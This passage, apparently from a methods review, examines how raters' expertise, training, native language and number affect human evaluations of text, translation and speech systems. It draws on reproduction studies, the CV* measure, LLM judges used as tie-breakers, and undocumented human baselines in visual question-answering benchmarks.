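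An effect of a tenth of a point doesn't matter when systems are far apart. The naturalness scores in Huang and colleagues' test run from 1.36 to 4.43, and no plausible change of listeners would put the worst system first. But three of the text-to-speech systems near the top score 4.23, 4.24 and 4.29. Five of the 15 text-to-speech systems also score higher than the human recordings, which contain some flaws of their own. A claim that one of these systems is the best, or that it sounds more natural than a person, therefore depends on who listened, what question they answered, and which human recordings they heard.

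## Experiments on expertise, training and native language in rating text

Replacing one group of raters with another can reverse which text they prefer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), two groups judged the same 150 pairs of short literary passages without knowing who had written them. In each pair, a human writer and a language model had imitated the same famous author. One group was 28 people from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. The other was 516 general readers with college degrees, recruited on Prolific.

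When asked which passage was better written, the MFA readers chose the AI's about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The paper gives odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which look more extreme because each is the square of the ordinary odds. Three MFA readers and 19 general readers judged each pair, so pooling all the judgments would give the AI about 53%, which doesn't represent either group.

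The general readers barely agreed with one another, at 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance, compared with 0.41 for the MFA readers. The general readers clearly favoured the AI, which suggests that their low agreement didn't come from careless rating, since careless raters would choose each side about half the time. The two groups seem to have reacted differently to style. MFA readers tended to reject passages that a detection program could easily identify as AI, partly because of clichés, and general readers were much less sensitive to this.

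Both groups preferred the AI's writing after the researchers gave one of the models, GPT-4o, extra training on the complete works of each of 30 authors. MFA readers chose the AI's text 58% of the time, and general readers chose it 70% of the time. A paper that omitted the type of reader would have hidden a disagreement about which writing was better in the first comparison, but only a difference in the size of the preference in the second.

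The MFA readers had also written the human passages, so they may have shared the writers' taste, though nobody judged their own passages. They earned $75 for every ten judgments of quality, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. The models date from 2024, and the two groups' judgments might differ in another way with current models.

A likely reason for the split is that people understand "better written" in different ways. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, used five existing datasets in which 101 people had judged stories by humans and models. For each person, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories that person would prefer, using 17 measurable features of the text. Readability and rich vocabulary mattered most to one of two clusters of readers, mostly non-experts, while themes, style and the story's emotional course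 mattered most to the other, mostly experts. However, the experts and the lay readers had judged different stories on different criteria, which may explain some of the difference between the clusters.

A rater without the right knowledge may miss an error in factual text, or be persuaded that it isn't one. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts review long research answers that they and a model judge had scored very differently. The experts accepted the model's verdict more often when the topic was close to their field than when it was within it. The review covered only ten questions of each kind, all chosen for strong disagreement, but it suggests that experts may provide a weaker check on a model judge when they work outside their own field.

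The choice of raters can also make a model judge look better or worse. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a comparison across 20 datasets in which language models' ratings correlated more closely with non-experts' ratings than with experts'.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) examines experts' ratings of ideas on criteria such as technical validity and market size. It finds wide differences between experts and notes that the same expert may change their mind over time. Readers therefore can't tell how another expert panel would have rated the same ideas, even if a paper describes its own panel precisely.

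### English teachers and crowd workers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested whether crowd workers could tell good stories from bad ones. They used 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a 2019 model whose stories often made little sense. Three English teachers rated all 400 from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Three Mechanical Turk workers from English-speaking countries, all with good work records, rated each story.

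The table shows how many points higher the human stories scored. The first row gives a range because the researchers had new workers rate the human stories on three different days.

| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, different people for each kind of story | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Workers, both stories on one screen | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
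| Teachers, each kind of story separately | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

On some days the workers saw almost no difference between the two kinds of story, while the teachers saw a large one. Lack of expertise seems to have been only part of the problem, though. On every criterion except grammar, workers who saw both stories together (second row) found more than half the gap that the teachers found. The teachers also had an advantage in the separate test because the same three people rated both sets, so their leniency did not affect the gap.

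Attention was another problem. On average, 42% of the workers' ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four questions. According to the platform's records, one worker averaged six minutes per story, but that worker had opened many tasks at once and typically took 13 seconds. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories and 87 on GPT-2's because they kept trying to work out what the strange passages meant. Hiring teachers cost only a little more, at $187.50 for 200 stories compared with $144 for the crowd workers.

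Neither group found a meaningful difference in grammar, which makes sense because GPT-2 usually wrote grammatical sentences. A paper that compared only grammar would have reached the same conclusion with either group.

Karpinska and colleagues replicated the teachers' result with three other teachers, whom they hired on a freelance platform. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reversed the order by having new teachers rate GPT-2's stories first, and these teachers also preferred the human stories on everything except grammar.

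Two of the original teachers also met to discuss 60 ratings on which they had disagreed most. In about 20% of cases, one of them now disagreed with their own earlier rating. One had also marked slang down as bad grammar, while the other had accepted it because it suited the story. Clearer instructions could have settled how to rate slang, whoever the raters were.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

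Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They took the outputs of leading translation systems from a 2020 competition, added human translations of the same news articles, and had crowd workers and professional translators rate them on the same scale from 0 to 6. For each language pair, six professionals between them gave each segment (roughly a sentence) three ratings. The crowd workers gave each segment one rating, with 276 people rating English to German and 70 rating Chinese to English.

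| Translations | Crowd workers' scores | Professionals' scores |
|---|---|---|
| English to German: 3 human | 5.04 to 5.31 | 4.32 to 5.16 |
| English to German: 7 machine | 4.85 to 5.11 | 3.32 to 3.95 |
| Chinese to English: 2 human | 5.03 to 5.09 | 4.29 to 4.34 |
| Chinese to English: 8 machine | 4.83 to 5.11 | 3.89 to 4.03 |

The professionals put every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd's scores for the two overlapped, and for Chinese to English the crowd ranked a machine translation first. The professionals apparently saw faults in the machine translations that the crowd missed. They weren't just stricter overall, because for English to German they scored the best machine translation 1.16 points lower than the crowd did, but the best human translation only 0.15 lower. In a separate exercise, other professionals marked individual errors, and most of the serious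 ones were mistranslations, which are easy to miss if the sentence reads well.

The crowd workers may also have rated good translations lower for not being literal. One of the German translations was a deliberate paraphrase, with different words and sentence structures. The professionals ranked it third, above all the machine translation systems, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to rate.

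However, the crowd ranked the machines against each other almost as well as the professionals did. For English to German, the two groups' rankings of the seven systems differed only in the order of two neighbours, which each group scored only 0.03 points apart or less. For Chinese to English, both groups put the same two systems last, and the professionals scored the other six within 0.06 points of each other, too close for their order to mean much.

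The two sets of scores on the same scale are better evidence about expertise than the more striking result Freitag and colleagues emphasise, that the competition's official ratings correlated poorly with the professionals' error marking. The official ratings and the error marking used different methods as well as different raters, and for English to German some of the official raters were translators.

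Crowd workers also did well in some earlier studies. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) cites research from 2009 and 2017 in which crowd ratings of translations resembled those of "experts". But those experts were developers of translation systems, and the systems were of an older kind whose errors were easier to notice. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) describes a 2020 study that found crowd workers suitable for judging most aspects of text quality, but recommended experts for judging usefulness and repetition.

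### A claim of human parity

These differences between raters mattered when Microsoft researchers announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that their system matched human translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Poor raters make this standard easier to meet, because noisier ratings make a real difference harder to detect. The raters were bilingual crowd workers, and Toral, Castilho and colleagues point out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) that the Microsoft paper gave no further details of how the researchers chose them or how well they knew the languages.

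Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of the same sentences. A statistical model turned the rankings into scores, where higher is better.

| Translation | Professionals | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google | −3.46 | −2.27 |

Both groups ranked the translations in the same order. The human translation led Microsoft's by 1.05 among the professionals, which was statistically significant, and by 0.38 among the non-experts, which wasn't. So by Microsoft's definition, the non-experts found parity and the professionals didn't. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. With two people in one group and three in the other, personal taste could also explain much of the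 gap. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) presents the same comparison and recommends professional translators as raters, but it uses the same five people, so it isn't a second test.

The choice of text mattered at least as much. The table covers only articles originally written in Chinese. Half of the test set was originally written in English and then translated into Chinese, which probably made it simpler. On those sentences, Microsoft's system scored slightly higher than the human translator, but the difference was not significant.

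Professional raters can also miss the difference between human and machine translations if they see too little text. In a 2018 study, Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators which of two translations better expressed the meaning of the Chinese text. When the translators saw single sentences, they chose the machine translation 50% of the time and the human one 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. When they saw whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%, a significant preference. In one article, the system had given the same app three different names, an error that nobody could find by reading one sentence. The description "professional translators rated the outputs" would fit both tests, even though their results differed.

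All these systems are old, and current ones make fewer such errors, but how people read still affects their judgments. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared professional translations of 15 recent novels with translations by a current type of system built on language models. Readers couldn't reliably tell which was which. Their preference for the human version was significant only when they read closely, and they often preferred whichever version they believed was human.

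*Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024) found that experts tended to score human translations higher than GPT-4's but did not reach a strong consensus on which was better.

Readers therefore need to know the raters' expertise whenever a paper compares a model with skilled people, judges literary quality or checks specialised facts. Expertise matters less when a paper compares basic grammar or systems of clearly different quality. The evidence that it matters less comes from only a few tests of older systems, so papers should still say who the raters were.

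### What short training changes

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether brief training helps people recognise machine-written text. Workers on Mechanical Turk each read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a person or a machine, GPT-3, had written each one. The workers were in four groups of 390 people each. One group received no training, and the other three received written advice on what to look for, three practice texts with the answers explained, or three practice pairs, each with one human text and one machine text.

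The last column of the table averages the published rates for the three kinds of text.

| Training | Correct judgments | GPT-3 texts judged human |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 64% |
| Written advice | 52% | 61% |
| Practice texts | 55% | 50% |
| Practice pairs | 53% | 50% |

Training hardly improved accuracy. Practice texts raised it from 50% to 55%, or one more correct answer for every 20 texts. This gain was statistically significant overall, but not for stories, news or recipes alone. The other two kinds of training made no significant difference.

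The share of GPT-3's texts that passed as human fell by 14 percentage points after either kind of practice. Raters answered "machine" more often, including for some texts by people, so their overall accuracy changed less. If a paper reports that 64% of a model's outputs passed as human but doesn't say whether the raters had practised, readers can't tell how much of that figure is due to the model and how much is due to raters who expected machines to write badly.

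Practice also changed what people paid attention to. In a sample of the raters' explanations, comments on spelling, grammar and style fell from 47% to 33%, while comments on content rose from 25% to 50%. This shift could matter more in ordinary ratings, where a fluent model's errors are mostly in the content. But Clark and colleagues tested only whether people could identify the source of a text, not whether training would change a ranking of systems.

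Three practice texts may also be too few. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, and most of the crowd workers rated only one or two. Raters still differ after long practice. The professionals who marked translation errors for Freitag and colleagues were trained in the method and each marked thousands of segments, but for Chinese to English, the strictest gave 79% more penalty points on average than the most lenient. Each of them rated every system, which limits the effect on the ranking, but the absolute scores depend heavily on who did the marking.

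Practice can also steer raters. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026), participants first rated a practice text that was clearly good or clearly bad. If they rated a good text low or a bad text high, the researchers asked them to reconsider. This catches people who have misread the scale or aren't paying attention, but it also teaches them what the researchers consider good. A paper that mentions only "a practice item" would omit this feedback.

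Readers therefore need to know what training the raters had when a result is an absolute rate, such as the share of outputs that pass as human or the number of errors per page. Training probably matters less when the same raters compare two systems, but these experiments don't test that.

### Native speakers and proficient speakers

Of the three factors, native language has the weakest evidence, because none of these experiments compares native and non-native raters who are otherwise alike. In Toral and colleagues' study, all three non-experts were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the two professionals was a native speaker of English. The professionals' stronger preference for the human translation could therefore come partly from a better sense of what sounds natural in English.

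Läubli and colleagues (2018) suggest that raters may find a literal translation more acceptable when it follows their own first language. In their study, the raters who compared the translations with the Chinese original were mostly native Chinese speakers. They rated the machine translations more favorably than the native English speakers who saw only the English. But the first group judged meaning and the second judged the quality of the English, so the study can't show whether native language caused the difference.

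Karpinska and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of native language directly. They repeated their ratings of human stories with workers from countries where English isn't the main language. Coherence averaged 3.45, compared with 3.92 to 4.11 among workers from English-speaking countries, and relevance was also lower. Weaker English may explain the lower scores, but the new group's agreement on coherence was no better than chance, so careless reading could also explain them. These workers didn't rate any of GPT-2's stories, so it's unknown whether they would have ranked the human stories and the model's differently.

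There is better evidence that being a native speaker is not enough. Freitag and colleagues' raters were all native speakers of the language they were reading, but the crowd workers still missed faults that the professionals saw. A native speaker of German also needs good English to notice that a German sentence mistranslates an English one, so papers on translation should describe the raters' knowledge of both languages. Similarly, the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study were all born and living in the United States or the United Kingdom, yet they disagreed with the MFA readers about which passages were better.

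Some recent papers report more about raters' language skills than whether they are native speakers. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which studies how people disagree about whether one statement follows from another, lists the first languages of its 21 annotators. Most were not native speakers of English, but on average they had started learning it before the age of eight, and they rated their own reading and writing highly. These details are more informative than the label "non-native speakers", although self-ratings are weak evidence. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, required its outside raters to pass a fluency certification in the language they would judge, wherever they lived. Its expert raters had a 30-minute language interview.

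The most useful detail to report depends on the criterion. If fluent second-language speakers can apply the criterion well, a proficiency test result is better evidence than a place of birth. Judging whether a joke works or a phrase sounds natural takes long experience of how people use the language, which such a test may not measure. For these criteria, it is reasonable to report native status and the variety of the language. The 2026 study of German text, for example, accepted people who described themselves as native speakers and lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Readers need the number of raters from each country to judge whether regional differences affected the scores.

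## What repeated evaluations show

The experiments on speech and text tested whether changing something about the raters would change the scores. In a reproduction, researchers instead repeat a published evaluation with new raters and keep everything else as close to the original as the available information allows. If the scores are similar, the missing details about the original raters probably didn't matter much for that result.

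### How the reproductions worked

ReproHum's partner laboratories presented their reproductions at ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks (in which several research groups work on the same problem and compare results). *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) covers the fifth and probably last edition.

Each laboratory repeated only part of a study, evaluating one criterion on one dataset, such as the readability of questions about children's stories. The organisers passed on the materials they had collected from the original authors. The two laboratories working on the same evaluation could not discuss it with each other, and they sent any questions to the organisers instead of the authors, to avoid influencing the outcome.

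The organisers first tried to settle every unclear point about the original evaluation. Belz and Thomson (2024) explain in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* that they gave this up because it was infeasible and because an evaluation should withstand minor differences. The laboratories then drafted a solution for each unclear point, the project team moderated, and both laboratories used the agreed version. For example, if nobody knew whether the original raters had seen the items in random order, both laboratories could agree to shuffle them. Their two runs would then be comparable, even if neither exactly matched the original.

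The organisers' second reason also affects how much a missing detail matters. We can learn little about the systems from a result that depends on something as small as the layout of the rating screen, and describing the layout in the paper would not make the result more useful.

### Measuring how close two results are

The project measures closeness with a method that *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) took from metrology, the science of measurement. One of the paper's examples is an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings gave results from 87.2 to 92 grams, mostly because conservators had removed dirt and corrosion in 1991. Someone who didn't know about the cleaning might have attributed the difference to the scales.

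A difference in ratings between two runs of an evaluation means little until one knows what else differed. *QRA++* (Belz, 2025) lists 22 conditions to compare. Eleven of them apply only to human evaluation, including the number of raters, their expertise, their training and the exact question. Different scores are expected when some conditions differ, but if all the conditions match and the scores still differ, the evaluation may have a problem. When a paper omits a condition, readers can't tell which case applies.

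The main measure is CV*, the coefficient of variation corrected for small samples:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* ÷ mean, where s* = s ÷ c₄

Here n is the number of runs, including the original, and s is the sample standard deviation of their scores. With very few runs, s tends to be too low, and dividing by c₄ corrects for this. For two runs, c₄ is 0.798. A lower CV* means the scores are closer together.

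One case in the 2025 report concerns a system by Yao and colleagues that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Five raters originally gave it an average of 4.71 for readability on a scale from 1 to 5, and five new raters gave it 3.85. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Subtract 1 from each score so that the scale starts at zero, which gives 3.71 and 2.85. Otherwise, CV* would depend on the number at which the scale happens to start.
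2. The mean is 3.28 and the sample standard deviation is 0.608.
3. Divide 0.608 by 0.798 to get 0.762.
4. Divide 0.762 by the mean of 3.28 to get 0.232.
5. Multiply by 1.125, which is 1 + 1/8, and by 100. Without rounding along the way, the result is 26.14%.

For two runs, the corrections almost cancel, so CV* is nearly the gap between the scores divided by their mean. Here that is 0.86 ÷ 3.28, or 26.2%.

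| Questions and answers from | Original | Reproduction | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference set | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.51 |
| Yao and colleagues' system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
| A baseline system | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.91 |

The ranking is the same in both runs. The new raters gave everything lower scores, but the new system's lead over the baseline hardly changed, from 0.63 to 0.71 points. A reader choosing between the two systems would make the same choice from either panel's scores, but a teacher deciding whether the questions are readable enough for a class would get a more favorable answer from the first panel.

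Belz and colleagues call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They based these bands on the values they had collected so far, so "medium" means that the variation is usual, not that it is acceptable. They also report the share of system pairs ranked in the same order, here three out of three.

A single reproduction may not reliably show whether an evaluation's results can be repeated. In 2024, Belz and Thomson listed an earlier reproduction of this readability test among the three most successful of the year.

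### A close match and a failure

One of the closest matches involves a 2021 study by Hosking and Lapata, in which crowd workers compared systems that rephrase questions. Workers saw two versions of a question and chose the one closer in meaning to the original. A system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| System | Original | Heidelberg | Illinois Chicago |
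|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Separator | −6 | −3 | 1 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −9 | −13 |
| DiPS | −39 | −46 | −45 |

The average CV* is 4.11, and the systems ranked in the same order in all three runs. Arvan and Parde carried out the Chicago run (*ReproHum*), and Steen and Markert carried out the Heidelberg run (*ReproHum #0744-02*, 2025).

Steen and Markert's repeat evaluation in Heidelberg differed from the original in several ways. They recruited on Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk, and 79% of their raters lived in the United Kingdom, while most Mechanical Turk workers are American. They asked about one criterion instead of three and limited each person to one batch of comparisons. The original workers could do as many as they liked, and the records don't show how many people took part. The scores hardly changed, so the missing number of raters made no visible difference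 to this result.

The task was unusually easy, however. VAE had copied the question in 46% of cases, which preserves its meaning perfectly, while DiPS often replaced important information with a placeholder for an unknown word. Steen and Markert wrote a fixed rule that picks an exact copy if there is one, then a version without placeholders, and otherwise chooses at random. The rule alone ranked VAE first and DiPS last. It swapped the middle two systems, the only pair without a statistically significant difference in the Heidelberg ratings. The researchers point out that current systems make far fewer such obvious mistakes.

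The failure concerns a 2022 study by August and colleagues, in which two raters, who could look things up online, checked computer-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. In *ReproHum #0033-05* (2025), Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues repeated the test with two new raters, who gave 300 ratings each. The table shows the percentage of definitions with an error.

| System | Both raters found an error: original | Both: reproduction | At least one did: original | At least one: reproduction |
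|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16 | 57 | 38 | 78 |
| GeDi | 33 | 51 | 52 | 78 |
| DExperts | 67 | 54 | 86 | 78 |

Under the stricter count, SVM went from the most to the least accurate system, and the average CV* was 58.71. Under the looser count, the new raters found no difference between the systems.

The two pairs of raters disagreed about which system was worst, although agreement within each pair was about the same, so readers could not have detected the problem from that agreement. Raters in the original evaluation disagreed with each other on 19% to 22% of definitions, and those in the reproduction on 21% to 27%. These shares are the "at least one" figure minus the "both" figure.

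Having only two raters doesn't fully explain the failure. Two other laboratories repeated August and colleagues' fluency test of the same three systems, again with two raters each, and both confirmed the original ranking. All the scores were lower, as Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) note in the title of *ReproHum #0033-3*. Two raters were enough to rank the systems on fluency, but checking scientific facts is harder and depends more on what each rater knows.

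### What the laboratories had to guess or replace

Even the closest matches relied on unpublished material. Steen and Markert used the original question batches and rating screen, neither of which was public. They also had to assume how Hosking and Lapata had combined the ratings before testing for significance, because the original paper doesn't explain it.

In *ReproHum #0669-08*, Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) repeated a test of how well systems preserve a sentence's meaning while making it more positive. The original paper showed its scores only in a bar chart, so the new team measured the bars in pixels to recover the numbers. The rating software was internal to the original researchers, so the new team built its own version. Six professional raters had done the original task after practising on ten examples and asking questions. The new team could not hire them, so it recruited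 six crowd workers and had to drop the practice session.

The average score fell from 84 to 63 out of 100, and the system originally ranked first came last. Onderková and colleagues suspect the missing practice session was the cause, because it isn't obvious what "preserving the meaning" involves when the task is to change the tone. They also suggest that people may have come to expect more of AI since 2021. Agreement among the new raters was poor (0.10, where 0 is chance). Much higher agreement among the original raters would point to the practice session, but the original paper gives no agreement figure.

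This paper did report the type of rater and the training. These details couldn't make the study repeatable, but they let the new team identify a likely reason for the difference. If the paper had only mentioned "six raters", the team would not have suspected the practice session.

A nearly complete description doesn't guarantee matching results either. Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, repeated an evaluation of a program that flags parts of a text that a translation has left out. They praise the original documentation, but the rating software no longer ran, and they could go ahead only because the original authors had saved a working copy. With the same data, screen and instructions, the new raters confirmed 14% of the flagged omissions, compared with 36% in the original. The paper reports a CV* of 19.56, but the formula gives 87, which indicates poor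 rather than medium reproducibility.

Two of the answer options help to explain the gap. Raters could mark a translation wrong because it left out something redundant, or correct even though something trivial was missing. The original raters chose the first option 107 times and the second 25 times, while the new raters chose the first 7 times and the second 103 times. Both groups may well have noticed the same omissions but drawn the line between "wrong" and "correct" differently. One new rater also studied public health instead of NLP, and both new raters spoke a different variety of German from the original raters in Zurich. With only two raters in each group, nobody can separate these explanations.

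### Whether more raters bring closer results

Belz and colleagues pooled 26 experiments from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 shared tasks. The table below sorts them by the number of raters in the original.

| Raters in the original | Experiments | CV* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 26.87, 58.71, 149.72 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.83, 7.18, 9.89, 28.16 |
| 4 | 3 | 18.35, 33.89, 55.52 |
| 5 or 6 | 2 | 25.85, 29.86 |
| 7 or more | 10 | nine from 1.08 to 22.36, and one of 84.78 |
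| Unknown | 4 | 4.11, 6.15, 10.46, 21.99 |

The number of raters in four original evaluations is still unknown, even after correspondence with their authors. The reproductions of those four used at least 42 people each, so the researchers count them with the larger studies. With those four included, CV* is below 23 in 13 of the 14 experiments with seven or more raters. The worst result came from an experiment with two raters, and results with three raters range from "very close" to the upper end of "medium". The pooled table also has a question mark in place of the number of raters for one reproduction in each of five experiments.

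The variance formula gives good reason to expect this pattern, since differences between raters matter less in a larger panel. But the larger studies were also more likely to have raters compare systems (nine of 14, versus two of the 12 smaller studies). In a comparison, one system's gain is usually another's loss, so strict raters can't pull every score down as they did in the readability test. This alone would lower CV* in the larger studies.

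It probably isn't the whole explanation, since the two comparisons with small panels have values of 28 and 34, higher than any of the nine with larger panels. But two comparisons are few, and their tasks may have been harder.

The response scale also matters. In seven of the nine experiments with a CV* below 11, raters had at most three possible answers. The two worst results both come from raters counting things in a text. For one of them, 131 people in the original experiment counted the facts that a text got right and wrong. CV* was 11.88 for the correct facts and 84.78 for the wrong ones, with the same number of raters.

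Wrong facts are presumably rarer, and CV* divides by the mean, so a small change in a small count produces a large CV*. For the scientific definitions, SVM's error rate rose from 16% to 57%, which gives a CV* of 112. If the researchers had instead reported the share of definitions without an agreed error, the same answers would have given 84% and 43%, for a CV* of 64.

The other result from counting, 149.72, is the highest in the table. Belz and Thomson report that the original raters in that evaluation were the paper's own authors, so the repeat changed the type of rater as well as the individuals.

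The table also leaves out a result that breaks the pattern. From a study of news headlines by Gabriel and colleagues, it includes only social acceptability, which had a CV* of 10.46 with 42 raters in the reproduction. Belz reports that overall quality, a second criterion in the same reproduction, had a CV* of 44.83 and that the order of the three systems on that criterion was completely reversed.

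The 26 results are not independent either. They come from 18 sets of authors, and the three low values for panels of three all come from the same set. Some values are based on two runs and others on three, and Belz and colleagues warn that these are not directly comparable. One experiment, for instance, has a CV* of 34.55 for the original and first reproduction, and 21.99 when the second reproduction is included.

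The pooled results fit the idea that more raters help, but they can't show how many are enough. Pandita and colleagues say there is very little data on how repeatability improves as the number of raters grows.

The sample also includes only studies whose authors replied and could supply the materials, so every laboratory started with far more information than the published paper contains. These reproductions can't show how often someone working from the paper alone would get the same result, though that person would be unlikely to get it more often.

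### Why a failed reproduction is hard to explain

When a reproduction fails, the cause could be a detail missing from the original paper, a known difference such as the platform, the chance selection of raters, or a mistake by either team. In their reproduction, Onderková and colleagues found that nine of their records had been corrupted on saving, although this barely affected their averages.

Repeating an experiment in two laboratories narrows the possible explanations for a result. Under the newer approach, pairs of laboratories have repeated seven experiments. In three, both laboratories confirmed the original ranking. In another three, one laboratory confirmed it at least largely and the other didn't. In the last, the two laboratories' results agreed more closely with each other than with the original.

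A missing detail can't easily explain the three splits between the laboratories, because both worked from the same materials and the same agreed solutions. In one split, four raters at each laboratory judged how informative meeting summaries were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The reference summaries scored 4.70 in the original evaluation, 4.60 at one laboratory and 2.40 at the other. Differences between the raters or an error at one laboratory are more likely causes than anything the paper left out.

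Two repeat evaluations also disagreed about three raters' rankings of fact-checking explanations. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, confirmed the original order, while a second team confirmed the order of only one of the three pairs. Both teams also recalculated the published scores from the original raters' answers, but according to Belz and Thomson, neither team's figures matched the paper's or the other team's. It is worth checking whether the original ratings produce a published score before asking why new raters disagree with it.

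The two laboratories agreed better with each other than with the original study in only one case, a comparison of text generators for fluency. Their results correlated at 0.75 with each other, but at −0.36 and 0.07 with the original. This is what one would expect if some undescribed feature of the original had affected its scores. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, who ran one of the two repeat evaluations (*ReproHum #0927-03*), had limited information about the original study and no access to its participant pool. But the laboratories also shared the agreed solutions and ran their tests years after the original, and either of these could have produced the same pattern.

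### Model judges as tie-breakers

In 2025 the organisers began using language models to help when human evaluations contradicted each other. They use as many different models as there were human raters per item, give them nearly the same instructions, and combine the answers in the same way. If the models agree strongly with one another, with the original evaluation and with one reproduction, Belz and colleagues consider the remaining evaluation more likely to be the outlier. They add that this wouldn't mean it was done carelessly, since its raters may have been unusual people.

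For the scientific definitions, the models agreed on errors in 25% of SVM's outputs, 35% of GeDi's and 85% of DExperts'. This ranking matches the original evaluation's, so the researchers think the original is probably closer to the truth. For the sentences made more positive, the models' results fell between those of the two human panels and didn't show which panel was more accurate.

The third case compared two summarisation systems. Raters in the original evaluation and at one laboratory preferred the first system, while raters at the other laboratory preferred the second. The models' rankings also favoured the first system, but the average ranks were 1.33 and 1.35, a net lead of about one comparison in fifty. With only two systems, a random choice would also match the original result half the time.

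Using models this way is also circular, since researchers trust a model judge because its ratings matched people's in earlier tests. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) acknowledge that model judges need to be checked against human evaluations, which brings back the cost they were meant to save. In a companion paper, *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (2025), they add that without such a check, it is hard to predict whether a judge will work in a new setting.

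An LLM judge that has learned the preferences of a few poorly described raters may also favour whichever of two conflicting panels shares those preferences. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) tested 11 models on 20 datasets and found that the models' reliability varied with the criterion and with the expertise of the human raters. Details about the raters therefore help readers decide when to trust an LLM judge. Using several models only partly helps, because models trained on similar text can share the same bias.

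Disagreements between raters are easier to settle when the question has a right answer. Specialists can look up whether a definition contains an error, and Florescu and colleagues also had experts rate the definitions from medicine and physics. Stronger models should also get better at this kind of checking. For a criterion such as fluency, no outside source can settle a disagreement, and the more direct remedy is to ask more people. In one of the fluency reproductions, van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2024) added eight raters to the two that the original design called for.

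## Human baselines with no description of the humans

In the studies described so far, people judged a model's output. Many papers instead have people do the same task as the model and use their score, called the human baseline, as the level the model has to reach.

Missing details can do more harm in a human baseline than in a comparison of two systems. A strict rater who judges both systems hardly changes the gap between them, but the ability of the people in a baseline affects only the human score. Suppose a model answers 75% of the questions on a biology test correctly. It looks better than people if the people were first-year students who scored 60%, and worse if they were virologists who scored 85%. A paper that gives only "human performance: 60%" leaves readers to guess which comparison it made. Test conditions also matter, since the same virologists might score much lower without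 reference books.

### Human scores in visual benchmarks

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduce benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. The list came from VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing vision-language models. A language model located the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry against the source.

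Of the 101 reports, 52 give no human baseline. The other 49 give one, but 28 of them (57%, or 27.7% of all the reports) omit the number of people it is based on. In the audits of language papers, a smaller share of papers omitted the number of raters.

Only one report gives a time limit for the participants, and only one gives the screen resolution. Of the 47 published human scores, 40 are above 70%, and authors often use the human scores to argue that models still have room to improve. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the reports.

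### The same questions under four viewing conditions

To find out how much the procedure matters, the researchers drew 96 items at random from each of ten benchmarks and cut each item down to two options, the right answer and one wrong one, so that guessing would give 50% on every benchmark. In the main study, 100 people online and 20 in a laboratory each answered 240 items. Another 33 people answered 192 of the 960 items with their original two to five options.

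The researchers varied how long participants saw the picture and whether they read the question before seeing it. Every participant worked under all four conditions, so differences between participants can't explain the results. The table gives the accuracy of the online participants in the main study. The model counts for the cued glimpse and free viewing come from comparing the published accuracies.

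| Condition | Time with the picture | Question first? | People's accuracy | Models that beat people (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 0.08 seconds | No | 66.9% | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 0.08 seconds | Yes | 68.7% | 13 |
| Free viewing | No set limit | No | 75.8% | 7 |
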